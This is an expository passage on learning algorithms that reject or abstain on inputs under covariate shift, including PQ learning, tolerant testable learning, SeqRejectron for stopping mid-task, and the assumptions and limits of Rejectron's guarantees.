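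Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, show that an easier kind of search is enough. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, splits the inputs by the label $h$ gives them. Within each part, it trains classifiers to flag test inputs but almost no training inputs, and rejects whatever they flag. This requires a "reliable" learner, which keeps one kind of error close to zero and minimizes the other.

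The split is necessary because without it, classifiers from the same class may not be able to separate training inputs from test inputs. Suppose the classifiers are lines through the origin of a plane. The training inputs are a point $u$ and its opposite $-u$, and the test inputs also include a point $v$ in another direction and its opposite $-v$. The labels of $u$ and $-u$ do not determine those of $v$ and $-v$, so the algorithm should reject only $v$ and $-v$. But a line through the origin puts opposite points on opposite sides, so it cannot separate one pair from the other. After the split, each part contains one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate those two points.

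Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any efficient PQ learner can be used to build an efficient reliable learner, so PQ learning is in general no easier than reliable learning. It also appears to be harder than ordinary learning. Rules that require several conditions to hold at once are easy to learn without a shift, but an efficient PQ learner for them would also give an efficient way to learn rules of the form "these conditions, or those, or those", which was a long-standing open problem when Kalai and Kanade wrote.

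More can be guaranteed when the training distribution has a known, simple form. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) assumes, for example, that the training inputs are Gaussian, while the test inputs may come from anywhere. Its algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average square is much larger on the test inputs than under the training distribution. It then removes the region where the polynomial is largest, since nearly all the test inputs there must be foreign. It repeats these two steps until it finds no such polynomial, then fits polynomials to the labels.

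For flat boundaries in $d$ dimensions, the running time is $d^{O(\log 1/\epsilon)}$ if the labels contain no errors. Previous PQ algorithms took time exponential in a power of $d$. With noisy labels, the exponent grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^4$, which is 10,000 at $\epsilon = 0.1$, before constants and logarithms. The algorithm is efficient in theory because the exponent does not depend on $d$, but it would be impossible to run in practice if its running time reached this bound.

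### Refusing the whole test set

Goel and colleagues also study testable learning with distribution shift, in which the learner may respond more crudely. It either refuses the entire test set or accepts it and labels every input. It must accept if there is no shift, and whenever it accepts, its labels must be accurate.

Earlier algorithms of this kind compare averages of powers and products of the features in the training and test data. A single extreme value can change these averages greatly. Suppose a test set has 10,000 values of one feature, all from a standard normal distribution except for one faulty reading of 1,000. The average square rises from about 1 to about 101, so the algorithm could refuse all 10,000 inputs because of that one reading.

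The tolerant version by Goel and colleagues first removes outliers, then accepts the test set if the total variation distance is below a constant multiple of $\epsilon$. It suits a user who expects a few bad inputs in every batch but wants to stop altogether after a larger change. If the shift affects a sizeable but identifiable part of the test set, PQ learning is more useful because it can still label the rest.

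### Stopping in the middle of a task

A robot or self-driving car makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the situations it meets next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this case. The learner gets an expert's actions in a training environment, but from the test environment it gets only the situations the expert encountered. For example, a carmaker might have full steering records from its own vehicles in one city but only dashcam footage from another.

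The learner produces a policy, which chooses an action in each situation, and a rule for when to stop. The rule should rarely stop the policy in the training environment. In the test environment, the policy's expected cost before stopping should be at most $\epsilon$ more than the expert's over the same period.

The proposed algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one main policy that fits all the expert's recorded actions, plus a small set of "validators" that also fit them. The system follows the main policy until any validator would act differently, and then stops. Applying Rejectron separately at every step would require tiny errors at each step to keep the total small, so the number of recorded runs needed would grow with the square of the number of steps.

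A small set of validators is enough, by the same symmetry argument that gave the chance of a new point falling outside a hull. Suppose we draw 20 policies at random, use 19 as validators and treat the remaining one as the expert's. Each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the main policy on a given run, so the chance that the expert's policy disagrees strictly before all 19 validators is at most 1 in 20. The expert's actual policy is fixed, not random, but Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to show that a suitable way of drawing the validators works whichever candidate is the expert's policy.

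If a policy involves no randomness and the total cost of a run is bounded, the number of runs needed does not depend on their length. With 1,000 steps per run, the step-by-step method needs about a million times as many runs, although both figures are upper limits. Stopping must also be safe, which it may be for a car that can pull over but is not for an aircraft in flight.

### What the guarantees assume

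All the basic guarantees require the class of rules to contain a correct one. If values above 12 actually belong to A, but the class contains only threshold rules, Rejectron will label 14 as B rather than abstain. A larger class reduces this risk, but it leaves more labels undetermined and requires more data.

When no rule is perfect, the guarantees weaken quickly. Suppose the best rule has an error rate of up to $\eta$ on both the training and test data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee that its error and rejection rates are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, this bound is about 3.5%.

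A classifier of cats and dogs has no correct label for a photograph of a horse. One can instead train a rule with the labels "known" and "new", using only known examples. Rejectron would then look for groups of test inputs that some rule in the class could call new without contradicting the training data. This could identify a cluster of lung scans that show a new disease. Rejectron would probably accept a single unusual scan in a large batch, because one error is within the tolerance.

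The algorithm needs its test inputs in advance, so it suits work done in batches. A website could run it on each day's images and send the rejected ones to a moderator. A self-driving car cannot wait for a thousand more views of an obstacle before classifying it. The car could use a rejection region computed from earlier test inputs, but the guarantee would hold only while new inputs came from the same $Q$.

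Even when the guarantee holds, the classifier may mainly reject inputs from groups that are rare in the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of commercial systems that judge gender from faces and are much less accurate for people with darker skin. They advise against PQ learning in such cases and recommend collecting more varied data or not using machine learning.

The search is the hardest requirement to meet with modern neural networks. Training usually finds a good rule, but it is not guaranteed to find the one that disagrees most with $h$ on the test inputs. If the search misses that rule, Rejectron stops too early and labels inputs it should have rejected. The user cannot directly detect this, because a failed search gives the same result as a test set with nothing left to reject.
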